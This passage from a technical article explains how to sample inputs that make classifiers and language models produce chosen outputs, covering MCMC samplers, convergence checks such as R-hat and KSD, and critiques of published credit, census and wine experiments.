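| ImageNet | 12.5% | 65.1% | 71.5% |
| PACS (photographs and artworks) | 16.4% | 31.2% | 56.9% |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | 16.5% | 38.6% | 40.2% |

A higher error rate isn't necessarily better, because more of the images may be mislabelled. Yu and colleagues varied the strength of the push towards errors on NICO++. Strengths of 1, 10 and 50 gave error rates of 8.6%, 40.2% and 73.8%, but above 20 they found many more images that no longer fit their category, such as an unrecognisable aeroplane. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut the error rate from 40.2% to 15.9%. Some of the errors this removed were probably mislabelled images. Others may have been real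 but unusual members of the category that CLIP also failed to recognise. Those are among the errors an analyst would most want to find.

Yu and colleagues do not report how many of the images people would accept as belonging to the requested category. Their main evidence that the labels are correct is indirect. They retrained the classifiers with the generated images added to the training data, and wrong labels would tend to lower accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy on NICO++ rose from 82.9% to 85.1% with RiskyDiff's images, compared with 83.3% with ordinary images from the same generator. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 79.7% with RiskyDiff's images and to 79.4% with ordinary ones, so most of the improvement came from having more images.

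### Prompts that people can read

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one, so an analyst can treat it as a classifier that runs once per token. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BAYESPROMPT*, ask which prompts would lead such a model to a given answer. Their guidance function for a prompt q and an answer a is

G(q) = −log P(a|q) − log P(q)

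The first term is low if the prompt makes the answer likely. The second is low if the language model assigns a high probability to the prompt. This second term serves as the reference distribution. At a temperature of 1, the Gibbs distribution is P(q|a), the posterior probability of the prompt given the answer.

Without the second term, a search typically finds "pseudoprompts", strings of symbols and word fragments from several languages. Many of these make the answer more likely than the real question does, so they aren't failures of the search.

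Nando Tezoh and colleagues sample readable prompts by starting from a question generated by a reverse model, which they trained on text with its tokens in reverse order so that it can produce a question from an answer. The sampler then proposes replacing, inserting or deleting tokens, and accepts or rejects each change. For the answer "Roger Federer", where the real question was about Wimbledon titles, one result was "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page".

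The sampler was tested on 371 question-and-answer pairs with a small language model of about a billion parameters. Another language model judged which of four methods had produced the prompt most likely to elicit the answer naturally, and it chose the sampler's prompt 329 times. But the three rival methods had started from random tokens, while the sampler started from a readable question. When one rival used the same prior and also started from the reverse model's questions, it came close to the sampler in fluency and the probability of the answer. With the prior but a random start, it still produced gibberish, so the prior wasn't enough by itself.

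The prior also has a drawback, because the sampled prompts made the requested answer somewhat less likely than the real questions did. In one example, the real question was about the youngest Formula 1 champion, and the requested answer was Sebastian Vettel. The sampled prompt was a fairly readable question about racing drivers, but the answer listed beside it is Lewis Hamilton.

### What a realistic reference can hide

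A realistic reference distribution can keep the answer from being meaningless noise, but it may also hide the classifier's oddest preferences. Pseudoprompts, for example, tell a reader little about what the model has learned, but they do control its output, and someone who screened them out would not discover this.

A generator can also leave out unusual combinations that people would easily understand. Oueslati and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to make small changes to a portrait so that a classifier detects a chosen attribute. The model succeeded for 98% of portraits when asked for a smile, but for only 1.3% when asked for beards on women. An earlier method that relies more on the classifier's gradient succeeded in 75% of the beard cases.

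Oueslati and colleagues see this as an advantage, because bearded women are rare in CelebA and the earlier method's beards looked pasted on. But it is a drawback for someone studying the classifier. If the classifier made mistakes on bearded women, this generator would almost never produce the images needed to reveal them, and the failed search might wrongly suggest that there were none.

Describing the permitted images in words can also be too restrictive. Zhou and colleagues tested a method that searches for text-to-image prompts. On a feature that seems to respond to wing-like patterns, it reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. They argue that words can't express some visual features. The low activation may also be due to the search, because another method that uses numerical vectors instead of ordinary words reached 16.5. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge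 that their reference distribution, natural images, may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

The right choice depends on who will supply the inputs. A lender who wants to know how a model treats ordinary applicants loses little by excluding impossible records. An engineer worried about attackers should permit much stranger inputs, because an attacker can submit any pixels or tokens that the system accepts. If the purpose is less clear, the analyst can ask the same question twice, once with a box that allows any values within set ranges and once with a generator trained on real data. If a behaviour appears only in the box, the analyst has to examine those inputs to find out whether it is noise or a real weakness.

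## Drawing the samples and checking the sampler

Drawing inputs directly from a Gibbs distribution requires the total weight Z, the sum of exp(−G/τ) over every permitted input, which nobody can compute for a network with 23 features. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this by moving from one input to the next. Each step compares the weights of only two inputs, so Z cancels. To include a reference distribution p₀, the analyst only has to add −τ log p₀(x) to G.

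### One step of MALA

Kıral and colleagues use MALA, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. Each step starts from the current input x.

1. Compute ∇G(x), the slope of the guidance function at x.

2. Propose a new input x′ = x − η∇G(x) + √(2ητ) ε, where η is the step size and ε is standard Gaussian noise.

3. Compute the acceptance probability, which is 1 or the following ratio, whichever is smaller:

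[exp(−G(x′)/τ) q(x|x′)] / [exp(−G(x)/τ) q(x′|x)]

4. Move to x′ with that probability. Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

Here q(x′|x) is the density with which the program proposes x′ when it is at x. The proposal is centred on x − η∇G(x), and the noise has a variance of 2ητ in each direction, so

q(x′|x) ∝ exp(−‖x′ − x + η∇G(x)‖² / (4ητ))

The slope makes downhill proposals more common than uphill ones. The weights exp(−G/τ) already favour low scores, so leaving out q would count that preference twice.

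For the one-feature classifier with G(x) = log(1 + exp(−2x)), a temperature of 0.1 and a step size of 0.5, the slope at x = 1 is −0.24, so the proposal is centred at 1.12. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the noise is −0.62, the proposed point is x′ = 0.50. The score rises from 0.127 to 0.313, and the weight falls to 0.155 of its previous value. The program is 5.21 times as likely to propose the reverse move, from 0.50 to 1, as this uphill one, so the acceptance probability is 0.155 × 5.21 = 0.81.

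Kıral and colleagues print the proposal density as exp(−‖x′ − x + τ∇G(x)‖²/(4τ)), with τ where η belongs. Their formula would give this move an acceptance probability of 0.19. If the steps are small, a program that used the formula would sample at a temperature of about τ/(2 − τ) instead of τ. The two temperatures are equal at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the program would sample at about 0.053. If their program uses the correct density, the error doesn't affect the published samples.

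MALA would be ordinary gradient descent on G if it had no noise or acceptance test. Xu and colleagues also tried a version that confined the generator's latent vector to typical ranges after each acceptance test. Its images were rated the most natural of the four sets they compared. However, confining the vector moves it without testing the move, so the images no longer follow the stated distribution.

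### Other samplers

Random-walk Metropolis proposes x plus random noise, without using the slope. A move and its reverse are then equally likely to be proposed, so q cancels and acceptance depends only on the scores. Booth and colleagues used this method for the CLEVR scenes, whose drawing program provides no gradient. They changed positions by adding Gaussian noise and drew each new colour from a list in which the current colour was the most likely.

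Random steps become inefficient when there are many features. A step in a random direction typically has only about a fifth of its length along the slope in 23 dimensions, and about 4% for an image with 784 pixels.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current input as a ball on a frictionless surface whose height is G/τ. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. One move can go much further than a MALA step, but the program must compute the slope at each small step. The user must also choose the path's length. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) chooses it automatically by stopping when the path starts to turn back. Booth and colleagues used NUTS to search the latent vectors of their digit and clothing generators.

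Diffusion guidance adds a move down the gradient of G to each denoising step of a diffusion model. Each image starts from fresh noise rather than from the previous sample in a chain, so there are no early samples to discard and the images are uncorrelated. Making an image takes one pass through the denoising steps, which is usually much faster than running a long chain with the same model.

Guidance is faster but less accurate. At each stage, the correct push depends on the average of exp(−G/τ) over all the finished images that could still emerge, but guidance usually computes G for a single estimate of the finished image. If a half-finished digit could still become a 1 or a 7, that estimate is a blur of the two, and the classifier's output for the blur may be unlike its output for either digit. Guidance normally has no acceptance test to correct the error.

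Sampling methods that move continuously need some care when features are whole numbers. In the two-feature credit model, an applicant with 4.4 inquiries and 24 months is on the decision boundary, but rounding to 4 inquiries raises the probability of "good" to 0.55. Proposing whole-number changes to one feature at a time is safer.

The slope can still help to choose which feature to change. In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) combine Wang–Landau sampling, which estimates how many inputs produce each output value, with Gibbs-with-Gradients, an existing method that favours pixels whose change is likely to be accepted. They explain that a sampler working through handwritten digits pixel by pixel wastes most of its time on the black background. The choice of pixel depends on the current image, so the acceptance ratio again needs the proposal probabilities in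 both directions.

| Inputs | Suitable sampler | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes | Random-walk Metropolis | Many wasted proposals |
| Tabular data, smooth model | MALA | Sensitive to the step size |
| Latent vectors | HMC with NUTS, or MALA | NUTS computes many slopes per sample |
| Counts, categories or tokens | Changes to one feature at a time | Slow when several features must change together |
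| Large images from a diffusion model | Diffusion guidance | Only approximate |

### Tree models

A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so the slope of G is zero almost everywhere and MALA becomes a random walk. It still samples from the right distribution, but its proposals don't depend on where the nearby thresholds are.

Kıral and colleagues replace the missing slope with that of a smoothed function, G_s(x), which is the average of G(x + σε) over Gaussian noise ε. A larger σ takes in a wider neighbourhood. The slope of the smoothed function is

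∇G_s(x) = (1/σ) × average of G(x + σε) ε

and a program can estimate it by evaluating G at a number of random offsets around x. It needs no derivative of the trees.

Suppose a tree has one split, with G = 1 below zero and G = 0 from zero upwards. If σ is 0.5, the smoothed slope at the split is −0.80. Kıral and colleagues omit the factor 1/σ, so their formula would give −0.40. If σ were 0.1, their value would be ten times too small. The omission only weakens the guidance, because MALA can use any rule for the slope as long as the same rule appears in q.

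A more serious problem is a shortcut in their code, which calculates the proposal densities as if the smoothed slope were the same at x and x′. The acceptance step ensures that the chain converges to the exact Gibbs distribution only if q is the density that the program really uses, although they maintain that it does so whatever the proposal. When q is that density, the ratio in step 3 makes moves from x to x′ exactly as frequent in the long run as moves from x′ to x.

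With the one-split tree, a temperature of 1, a step size of 0.5 and σ = 0.5, we can check the balance for the points −1 and 0. The frequency of a move is the product of the starting point's weight, the density of the proposal and the acceptance probability. (The weights and densities below leave out constants that are the same for both moves.)

| | From −1 to 0 | From 0 to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the starting point | 1 | 2.72 |
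| Smoothed slope at the starting point | −0.11 | −0.80 |
| Density of the proposal | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Acceptance probability, true densities | 1 | 0.63 |
| Frequency, true densities | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Acceptance probability, shortcut | 1 | 0.82 |
| Frequency, shortcut | 0.64 | 0.83 |

With the shortcut, moves from 0 to −1 are 31% more frequent than moves back, so the chain leaves the low-scoring side too often. The result is approximate, but the error shrinks as the steps get smaller relative to σ. An exact alternative is to draw the random offsets once, keep them for the whole run, and compute the slope estimate at both ends of every step. If the chain accepts a move, it can reuse the second estimate for its next proposal, so only rejected moves require extra computation.

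### R-hat and effective sample size

A chain needs time to reach the inputs with low scores, so analysts discard its early part, the burn-in. They also run several chains and check that these agree, usually by computing R-hat separately for each feature. For long chains, R-hat is about √(1 + V/W), where W is the average variance within the chains and V is the variance of the chains' means. It is close to 1 if the chains agree and larger if their means are far apart. Current versions first split each chain in half, which also detects a chain that is still drifting.

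Many users have accepted R-hat values up to 1.1, a limit that dates from 1992. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) recommend at least four chains and a limit of 1.01. At 1.1, the standard deviation of the chains' means is 46% of the standard deviation within a chain, compared with 14% at 1.01. Vehtari and colleagues found that R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before the chains have converged. This can happen when the early steps pull all the chains towards the middle of the distribution before they spread out again.

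Effective sample size measures how much information is left after allowing for the similarity of successive draws. For one chain of N draws it is

N / (1 + 2 × sum of the autocorrelations)

where the autocorrelations are the correlations between draws one step apart, two steps apart and so on. If these are 0.9, 0.81 and so on, they add up to 9, and 10,000 draws are worth 526 independent ones. Keeping only every tenth draw leaves 1,000 that look much less alike but are worth only 483. Thinning therefore saves storage and adds no information.

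Vehtari and colleagues recommend a total effective size above 400, partly because R-hat is unreliable below that. The effective size depends on the quantity being estimated and is often lower for extreme values than for averages, so they also recommend computing it separately for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

### Regions that the chains miss

Low-scoring inputs can form separate regions, called modes, with high scores in between. Liu and colleagues warn that ordinary samplers easily get stuck in one mode. For example, the two support vector machines disagree in a small central disc and a thin outer ring, with a gap 1.14 wide between them. At a low temperature, a chain that takes small steps will almost never cross that gap.

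If four chains all start in the ring and travel round it, their samples match and R-hat is close to 1, but the sample contains no points from the disc. Checking the scores doesn't reveal the omission either, since every sampled point shows the disagreement. The analyst can find the disc only by starting a chain in or near it, which is why Vehtari and colleagues advise widely varied starting points. For a credit model, these could be real applicants from both classes and random points from the permitted box.

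Even with one chain in the disc, the older R-hat would miss the problem. The horizontal coordinate averages zero in both regions, so the chains' means agree. Vehtari and colleagues also compute R-hat for the distance of each value from the median, a step they call folding. These distances are much smaller in the disc, and the folded R-hat comes out at about 1.4. (They also replace values by ranks, to cope with extreme values, which this figure leaves out.)

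Starting the chains at varied points reveals separate regions but doesn't show how large they are. With one chain in the disc and three in the ring, a quarter of the pooled sample lies in the disc, although the correct share is about one in seven. To get the proportions right, the chains must move between the regions many times. In two dimensions, occasionally proposing a point drawn at random from the whole box would be enough, but with 23 features such a proposal would rarely land on a low-scoring input.

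### Kernelized Stein discrepancy

R-hat and effective sample size use only the sampled values. A program with the wrong acceptance formula can pass both checks, because its chains all converge to the same wrong distribution. Kernelized Stein discrepancy (KSD) compares the sample with G.

It uses s(x) = −∇G(x)/τ, the slope of the log density, which doesn't involve Z. If x follows the Gibbs distribution, then for a wide range of smooth functions g the average of g′(x) + g(x)s(x) is zero. For example, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 has s(x) = −x. With g(x) = x, the expression becomes 1 − x², which averages zero as it should. A sample with mean 0 and a variance of 1.2 would give −0.2 instead. KSD is the largest such average over a whole family of functions, defined by a kernel, which is a measure of similarity between two inputs. It reduces to a formula over pairs of sampled inputs:

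KSD² = (1/n²) × sum of k_p(x_i, x_j) over all pairs

where k_p is a function built from the kernel and s.

A single KSD value is hard to interpret because even a perfect sample has a KSD above zero. Liu, Mackey and Oates (2026), in *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method*, show that for n independent draws from the correct distribution, the expected value of KSD² is the mean of k_p(x, x) divided by n. This expected value depends on the kernel, the number of features and the slope of G. To judge a KSD value, the analyst needs its null distribution, the range of values that correct samples of the same size would give.

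That distribution generally has no simple formula. *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (2016), which Kıral and colleagues cite for the measure, estimates it by resampling. A common version, the wild bootstrap, recomputes the sum many times, giving each input a new random sign each time. If the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, the sample fails the test at the 5% level.

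MCMC draws need a modified version of the test because successive draws are correlated. *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit* (2016) notes that this correlation can change the null distribution significantly. It uses signs that flip only occasionally, so neighbouring draws usually have the same sign. The software described in *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (2026) offers both versions.

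KSD is easier to use for comparing settings with the same G and kernel. Liu, Mackey and Oates ran a Langevin sampler without an acceptance test for 1,000 steps at various step sizes. A step size of about 0.01 gave the lowest discrepancy and the most accurate estimates of the means and variances.

KSD has two weaknesses for questioning classifiers. In its usual form, it requires a density without jumps. For the one-split tree, s(x) is zero on both sides of the split, as it would be for a uniform distribution, so KSD would penalise a correct sample for having more points on the low-scoring side. KSD is also poor at detecting missed regions. The value of s(x) inside one region does not depend on how much probability lies in another, so a good sample from the ring alone could score almost as well as a sample from both ring and disc.

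### The two FICO runs

Kıral and colleagues report sampler diagnostics for two of their FICO experiments: the comparison of logistic regression with XGBoost and the search for parameter-sensitive applicants.

| | Disagreement | Parameter sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Step size | Not given | 0.05 |
| Chains | 4 of 20,000 steps | 4 of 10,000 steps |
| Inputs kept after burn-in and thinning | 6,000 | 2,000 |
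| R-hat | Not given | 1.05 (average over features) |
| Effective sample size | About 3,780 | Not given |
| KSD | 0.57 | 1.14 |

(The figure of 2,000 follows from discarding 5,000 steps per chain and keeping every tenth draw.)

The evidence is better for the disagreement run. Its effective size is far above 400, with about 21 steps for the equivalent of one independent draw. The formula that Vehtari and colleagues recommend also compares the chains, and it gives a value close to the number of regions when chains are stuck in different ones. If the effective size comes from that formula, it implies that the four chains agreed. If it is the sum of separate estimates for each chain, it doesn't measure agreement. A single number for 23 features also doesn't show how well the run sampled the extremes, and the most interesting result, the applicants with a dozen or more new accounts, lies in the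 tail of one feature.

In the parameter-sensitivity run, the average R-hat is 1.0485, with a spread of 0.008, which is above the recommended limit of 1.01. If the spread is a standard deviation across features, the limit is almost five standard deviations below the average, so probably none of the 23 features met it.

This R-hat implies that V/W is about 0.1, which is what chains of ten independent draws each would give. The effective size of the whole run would then be roughly 40 independent draws, or 80 if the program split each chain in half. Estimates from so few chains are imprecise, but 40 to 80 is well short of 400. The broad shapes in the published plots may still be right, because this much disagreement between chains widens the pooled distribution by only about 5%. Small peaks and modest differences between features are less trustworthy.

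The two KSD values use different kernels and come without a null distribution, so the second value being twice as large doesn't necessarily mean the second run was worse. The second run used a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2. With the usual form of that kernel and 23 features, k_p(x, x) is at least 23/0.2² = 575. Even 2,000 independent draws from the exact target distribution would then have an average KSD² of at least 0.29, or a KSD of about 0.54. About half the reported 1.14 could come from the kernel and the sample size alone.

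The first run used an inverse multiquadric kernel, which falls off more slowly with distance. With common settings for that kernel, the corresponding minimum for 6,000 draws is about 0.06. That figure leaves out the contribution from the slope of G, which could be much larger. XGBoost also makes G discontinuous, so the first value would be doubtful even with a null distribution. If the run used the sigmoid conversion without a correction, the total weight is infinite, so there is no distribution for the sample to match.

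Simple checks can also be informative. In a third FICO experiment, which looked for inputs near the decision boundary, the 500 generated applicants had a mean probability of "bad" of 0.525, with a standard deviation of 0.017. The question is symmetric around 0.5, so roughly half of a converged sample should fall on each side. If the probabilities were normally distributed with this mean and standard deviation, only about 7% would be below 0.5. The chain may have approached the boundary from the "bad" side and stayed on that side.

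Checking the sampler cannot reveal a badly chosen objective. The parameter-sensitivity run used cross-entropy, which in the two-feature model favours the applicant whose class hardly ever changes, so even a perfect sampler would favour that applicant.

### Computing cost

Booth and colleagues timed their samplers on one GeForce 1080, a graphics card from 2016. The times include running the generator or the drawing program.

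| Inputs | Seconds per step | Usual number of samples | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.18 | 2,000 | 39 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 1.96 | 2,000 | 65 minutes |
| CLEVR scenes | 3.75 | 500 | 31 minutes |

At these speeds, searching for ambiguous images between all 45 pairs of digits would take about 30 hours, although the searches can run in parallel on several machines. Booth and colleagues chose the number of samples by weighing computing time against results, because they consider when to stop sampling an unsolved problem. They judged success by whether the classifier's confidence matched the target, which doesn't show whether the sampler missed a region.

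Kıral and colleagues ran each of their experiments in minutes on an Apple M1 Pro laptop. Their FICO network has only about 7,500 parameters. A MALA step requires one new slope, whereas a single NUTS sample can require hundreds. Some questions take more computation per step. A parameter-sensitivity score requires running every input through many altered copies of the network, and the smoothed slope for trees requires many evaluations of G.

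The number of steps per independent draw matters as much as the time per step. The parameter-sensitivity run took 500 to 1,000 steps per independent draw, if the rough estimate of its effective sample size is right. Reaching an effective sample size of 400 would take five to ten times as many steps as that run, which should still take no more than a few hours on the same laptop.

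## Reading the sample and judging how common the behaviour is

Even when the sampler has worked properly, a generated sample only shows what inputs that produce a given behaviour tend to look like. Analysts often want to know other things, such as which applicants are most likely to make the model uncertain, or how often it is uncertain. The sample alone does not show either, although it is easy to read it as if it did.

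### Long credit histories and uncertain predictions

Kıral and colleagues plotted the features of 500 generated applicants near the decision boundary of their FICO network. The number of months since an applicant first opened an account varies widely in the real data, but its distribution in the generated sample has a sharp peak near 400 months, or about 33 years. They conclude that the model associates long credit histories with greater uncertainty.

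The plot shows how long the credit histories of uncertain applicants are. The conclusion is about how often applicants with long histories are uncertain. Bayes's rule connects the two:

P(uncertain | history) = P(history | uncertain) × P(uncertain) / P(history)

The generated sample provides only the first term on the right. P(history) depends on the reference distribution, and leaving it out can produce a pattern that has nothing to do with the classifier. Take the two-feature credit model and call an applicant uncertain if the probability of "good" is between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the reference distribution consists of 10,000 applicants, and in each row of this table their inquiries are spread evenly from 0 to 10:

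| Months since last new account | Applicants | Uncertain applicants | Share of all uncertain applicants | Chance of being uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 7,000 | 1,135 | 70% | 16% |
| 20 to 40 | 2,000 | 324 | 20% | 16% |
| 40 to 60 | 1,000 | 162 | 10% | 16% |

Most applicants with uncertain predictions opened an account recently, but only because most applicants did. The chance of an uncertain prediction is the same in every row.

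An analyst could test the conclusion about the FICO network by drawing a large sample from the reference distribution, grouping it by length of credit history, and computing the share of each group with a probability near 0.5. The conclusion holds if that share rises with length. Kıral and colleagues compare the generated sample with real applicants, but those applicants are the right baseline only if the reference distribution resembles them. If the reference distribution is uniform over the recorded range, the right baseline is a flat line.

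Even compared with a flat line, the peak wouldn't support their conclusion that longer histories mean more uncertainty. If that were true, applicants with 600 months should be at least as common in the sample as those with 400, but the sample is concentrated around 400.

The peak may also come from the sampler. The longest credit history in the FICO data is 803 months, so 400 is about the middle of the range. A chain that started in the middle and hardly moved along this feature would leave a peak there.

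Several other features also vary much less in the generated sample than in the real data. Kıral and colleagues suggest that the model focuses on a specific subset of values when it identifies borderline cases. But requiring a probability near 0.5 puts only one condition on 23 features, and changes in some features can usually offset a change in another. In a linear model with independent, equally influential features, the condition would reduce each feature's variance by only about 4%. Sharp peaks on many features suggest that the chain explored a small part of the boundary, or that a penalty kept it there. New chains started from different points would show whether the peaks move.

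Another feature counts the accounts on which the applicant was at least 60 days late with a payment. The generated sample has a stronger peak at zero than the real data. Kıral and colleagues suggest that applicants with few or no late payments are hard to classify because they lack strong indicators of either good or bad risk. However, a clean record could be a strong sign of good risk. The analyst would again need to compare the share of uncertain predictions between applicants with no late payments and those with several.

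### Applicants sensitive to the model's parameters

Kıral and colleagues compared these borderline applicants with a sample generated to find parameter-sensitive applicants, whose predicted class should change if the network's parameters changed slightly. The total number of accounts had a similar distribution in both samples, but the number of inquiries in the past six months was mostly low among borderline applicants and covered a wider range in the parameter-sensitive sample.

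The reference distribution can't explain this difference if both runs used the same one. A simpler explanation than the one Kıral and colleagues suggest is that the network's first layer multiplies each feature by parameters, so a small change in a parameter has a larger effect on an applicant with many inquiries. They suggest that people with frequent inquiries may have more diverse financial behaviour, but the same pattern appeared in the two-feature model, which contains no information about financial behaviour beyond its two features.

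The wider range could also mean that the sensitivity question had little effect. If the score hardly varies from one applicant to another, the sampler mostly reproduces the reference distribution, which is broad. To check this, the analyst can repeatedly make small changes to the parameters and count how often the generated applicants change class.

### A direction without a size

Most of the counterfactuals for the Black Latin American woman in the census data changed her to a Western European man. Kıral and colleagues argue that the bias towards men is easier to see in these records than in the model's coefficients for female and male, which differ by only 0.132. I agree, but a sampler can make a small effect look large.

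Take two records that differ only in sex. Switching from female to male raises the logit by 0.132 and the odds of a high-income prediction by 14%. It therefore lowers the cross-entropy by at most 0.132. Without a penalty for distance, the male record gets at most exp(0.132/τ) times the weight of the female one:

| Temperature | Effect of the switch on the odds | Largest possible share of men in the sample |
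|---|---|---|
| 1 | +14% | 53% |
| 0.1 | +14% | 79% |
| 0.01 | +14% | More than 99.99% |

The model is the same in every row. A sample made up almost entirely of men would show that the model favours men, but not by how much.

The published formula also penalises squared distance from the original record, which makes the male majority harder to explain. The data have one column for female and another for male. If both run from 0 to 1, switching sex adds 2 to the penalty and lowers the cross-entropy by at most 0.132. Each male record would then have less weight than the matching female one, so most of the sample should have stayed female at any temperature. Something outside the published formula must have produced the male majority, perhaps a much weaker penalty or the way the program handles categories.

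A second example gives further reason to doubt that the first sample reflected a large effect of sex. Kıral and colleagues took a married white Latin American man with a predicted income above $50,000 and generated similar records with a lower prediction. Age, education and working hours fell, but none of the categorical features changed. In a logistic regression, switching sex changes the logit by the same amount in both directions, so if the effect were large, some of the records in the second sample should have changed from male to female.

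Measuring the effect requires changing only the sex columns in many records and noting how much the prediction changes. With these coefficients, a woman with a 30% probability of a high income would have a 33% probability as a man. The coefficients for region of origin would give the corresponding figure for a change to Western Europe.

### Combinations hidden by single-feature plots

Plots of one feature at a time can hide a simple pattern. In the two-feature credit model, with 0 to 10 inquiries and 0 to 80 months permitted, the applicants near the boundary lie along a sloping line. On separate plots, inquiries are spread evenly from 2 to 10 and months evenly from 0 to 80, so a reader would see no relationship between them. If the reader combined values from the two plots at random, only about 19% of the resulting applicants would have a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

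An analyst can test whether the behaviour depends on combinations of features by shuffling each column of the generated sample separately. This leaves every single-feature plot unchanged but breaks the links between features. If the behaviour largely disappears when the classifier runs on the shuffled inputs, it depends on combinations.

In the wine experiment, Kıral and colleagues generated 50 wines for which a random forest's prediction of the grape variety is uncertain but a single decision tree's is certain. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, whereas a single fully grown tree gives nearly every input a definite class, so the selection of these wines probably depends mostly on the forest's uncertainty.

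These are some of the average measurements, with the three grape varieties as classes 0, 1 and 2:

| Measurement | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total phenols | 2.84 | 2.26 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Flavanoids | 2.98 | 2.08 | 0.78 | 2.11 |
| OD280/OD315 (a ratio of light absorption) | 3.16 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Proline | 1,116 | 520 | 630 | 1,201 |

The generated wines have the phenols and light absorption of class 2, the flavanoids of class 1 and a proline level closest to class 0. This may be why the forest's prediction is uncertain. Trees that rely on proline would tend to predict class 0, and those that rely on light absorption would tend to predict class 2.

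Flavanoids are a type of phenol, and the two measurements are normally related. The generated wines average 25% more flavanoids than total phenols, compared with at most 5% more in any of the real classes. (The two measurements must use different scales, since a part can't exceed the whole.)

Averages can also make it look as if wines combine high proline with a low absorption ratio when some have only the first and others only the second. In this sample, at least 48% of the wines must have both. Proline has a standard deviation of 233 and the absorption ratio one of 0.39. By Cantelli's inequality, which applies to distributions of any shape, at most 32% of the wines have proline below 858 and at most 20% have a ratio above 2.46.

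These limits are two standard deviations from the class averages. Nearly half of the generated wines, and possibly more, therefore have too much proline to be typical of class 1 or 2 and too low a ratio to be typical of class 0. Comparing each generated wine with the most similar of the 178 real ones would show how unusual the combinations are.

### Why a sample gives no frequency

Kıral and colleagues chose to generate 500 borderline FICO applicants, so that number doesn't show how common such applicants are. A sampler could return the same 500 whether borderline cases made up 30% of the permitted inputs or one in a billion. Their frequency depends on the total weight Z, which MCMC never computes. XGBoost and logistic regression disagree on 90.1% of the generated sample and 5.5% of the test records. For the same reason, the first figure measures how well the search worked, and only the second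 estimates how often the models disagree in practice.

The direct way to estimate a frequency is to draw inputs from the reference distribution and count how many show the behaviour. If 1% of inputs show it, 10,000 draws give about 100 cases and a relative error of around 10%. If one in a billion shows it, the same accuracy takes 100 billion draws.

Wang–Landau sampling can estimate much smaller shares. Fugao Wang and David Landau published it in 2001 as a way to count how many arrangements of a physical system have each energy. Liu and colleagues replaced the energy with a classifier's logit to estimate how many inputs produce each logit value.

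### Wang–Landau sampling, step by step

The analyst first divides the range of logits into bins. Liu and colleagues used 400 bins, each one unit wide. The program keeps two numbers for each bin: S, the estimated logarithm of how many inputs it contains, and H, the number of recent visits. Both start at zero.

1. From the current input x, propose a changed input x′.

2. Accept the change with probability exp(S(x) − S(x′)), or 1 if that is smaller, where S(x) is the current estimate for the bin containing x. If one direction is more likely to be proposed than the other, include the proposal probabilities as in MALA.

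3. Add a fixed amount, ln f, to S for the bin that the walk is now in, and add 1 to its H.

4. Repeat these steps until the visits are roughly even. Liu and colleagues require the gap between the most and least visited bins to be smaller than the average number of visits.

5. Halve ln f, reset every H to zero, keep the values of S and start the next round.

Suppose there are only two bins, holding 999 inputs and one input. At first the walk spends nearly all its time in the large bin. Each visit raises S for that bin, so the walk becomes more likely to accept a move out and less likely to accept a move back. The walk visits both bins about equally often when S is 6.9 higher for the large bin, because exp(6.9) is about 999. The difference in S therefore gives the ratio of the bin sizes. Halving ln f makes this estimate more precise, and the ratio can be converted into counts because the total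 is known to be 1,000 inputs.

The same method could bin inputs by the guidance function G to estimate what share of the permitted inputs scores below any threshold. Multiplying each bin's count by exp(−G/τ) and summing would also give Z at any temperature. To estimate a frequency under a reference distribution p₀ instead of counting all inputs equally, the analyst would multiply the acceptance ratio in the second step by p₀(x′)/p₀(x).

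### What two networks do with most possible images

Liu and colleagues first tested their method on black-and-white images of five by five pixels. There are only about 34 million (2²⁵) such images, so they could run every one through the classifier. The estimated distribution almost exactly matched the full count. The classifier distinguished 0s from 1s with 99.7% accuracy on test images, but most of the 34 million images had logits around −5, so it classified them as 0s.

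They then trained a convolutional network to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST images, with a test accuracy of 97.8%. The images have 28 by 28 pixels and 256 shades of grey. Ordinary Wang–Landau sampling, which changes random pixels, took about ten days to complete 60 million steps and explored only logits from −55 to −53. When gradients guided the choice of pixels, the sampler covered logits from −55 to 18 within two rounds.

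Most possible images had logits near −55, while test images had logits between −20 and 12. The network was therefore more confident that most possible images were 0s than about any real 0. Liu and colleagues inspected hundreds of sampled images and found no recognisable digits. Images with higher logits more often had a black background, and the researchers suggest that the network relies heavily on the background.

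Their counts for this network can't all be right. They report that images with a logit of 18 are e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer than those near −55. But only 256⁷⁸⁴ images exist, or about e⁴³⁴⁷, so a group that rare would contain far less than one image, and the sampler found images there. The estimate must be wrong by a factor of at least e¹¹⁵⁰, presumably because the run had not converged. Anyone can check the claim that most images have very negative logits without these counts, by giving the network random noise.

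The second network, a ResNet-18, classified every test image correctly. Its logits went down to about −220, and the sampler was slow to reach the range that contains real digits. Liu and colleagues draw no conclusions about its output distribution because the run was still converging. They also have no proof that Wang–Landau sampling with gradient-guided proposals converges in general.

### Precision and recall from people's labels

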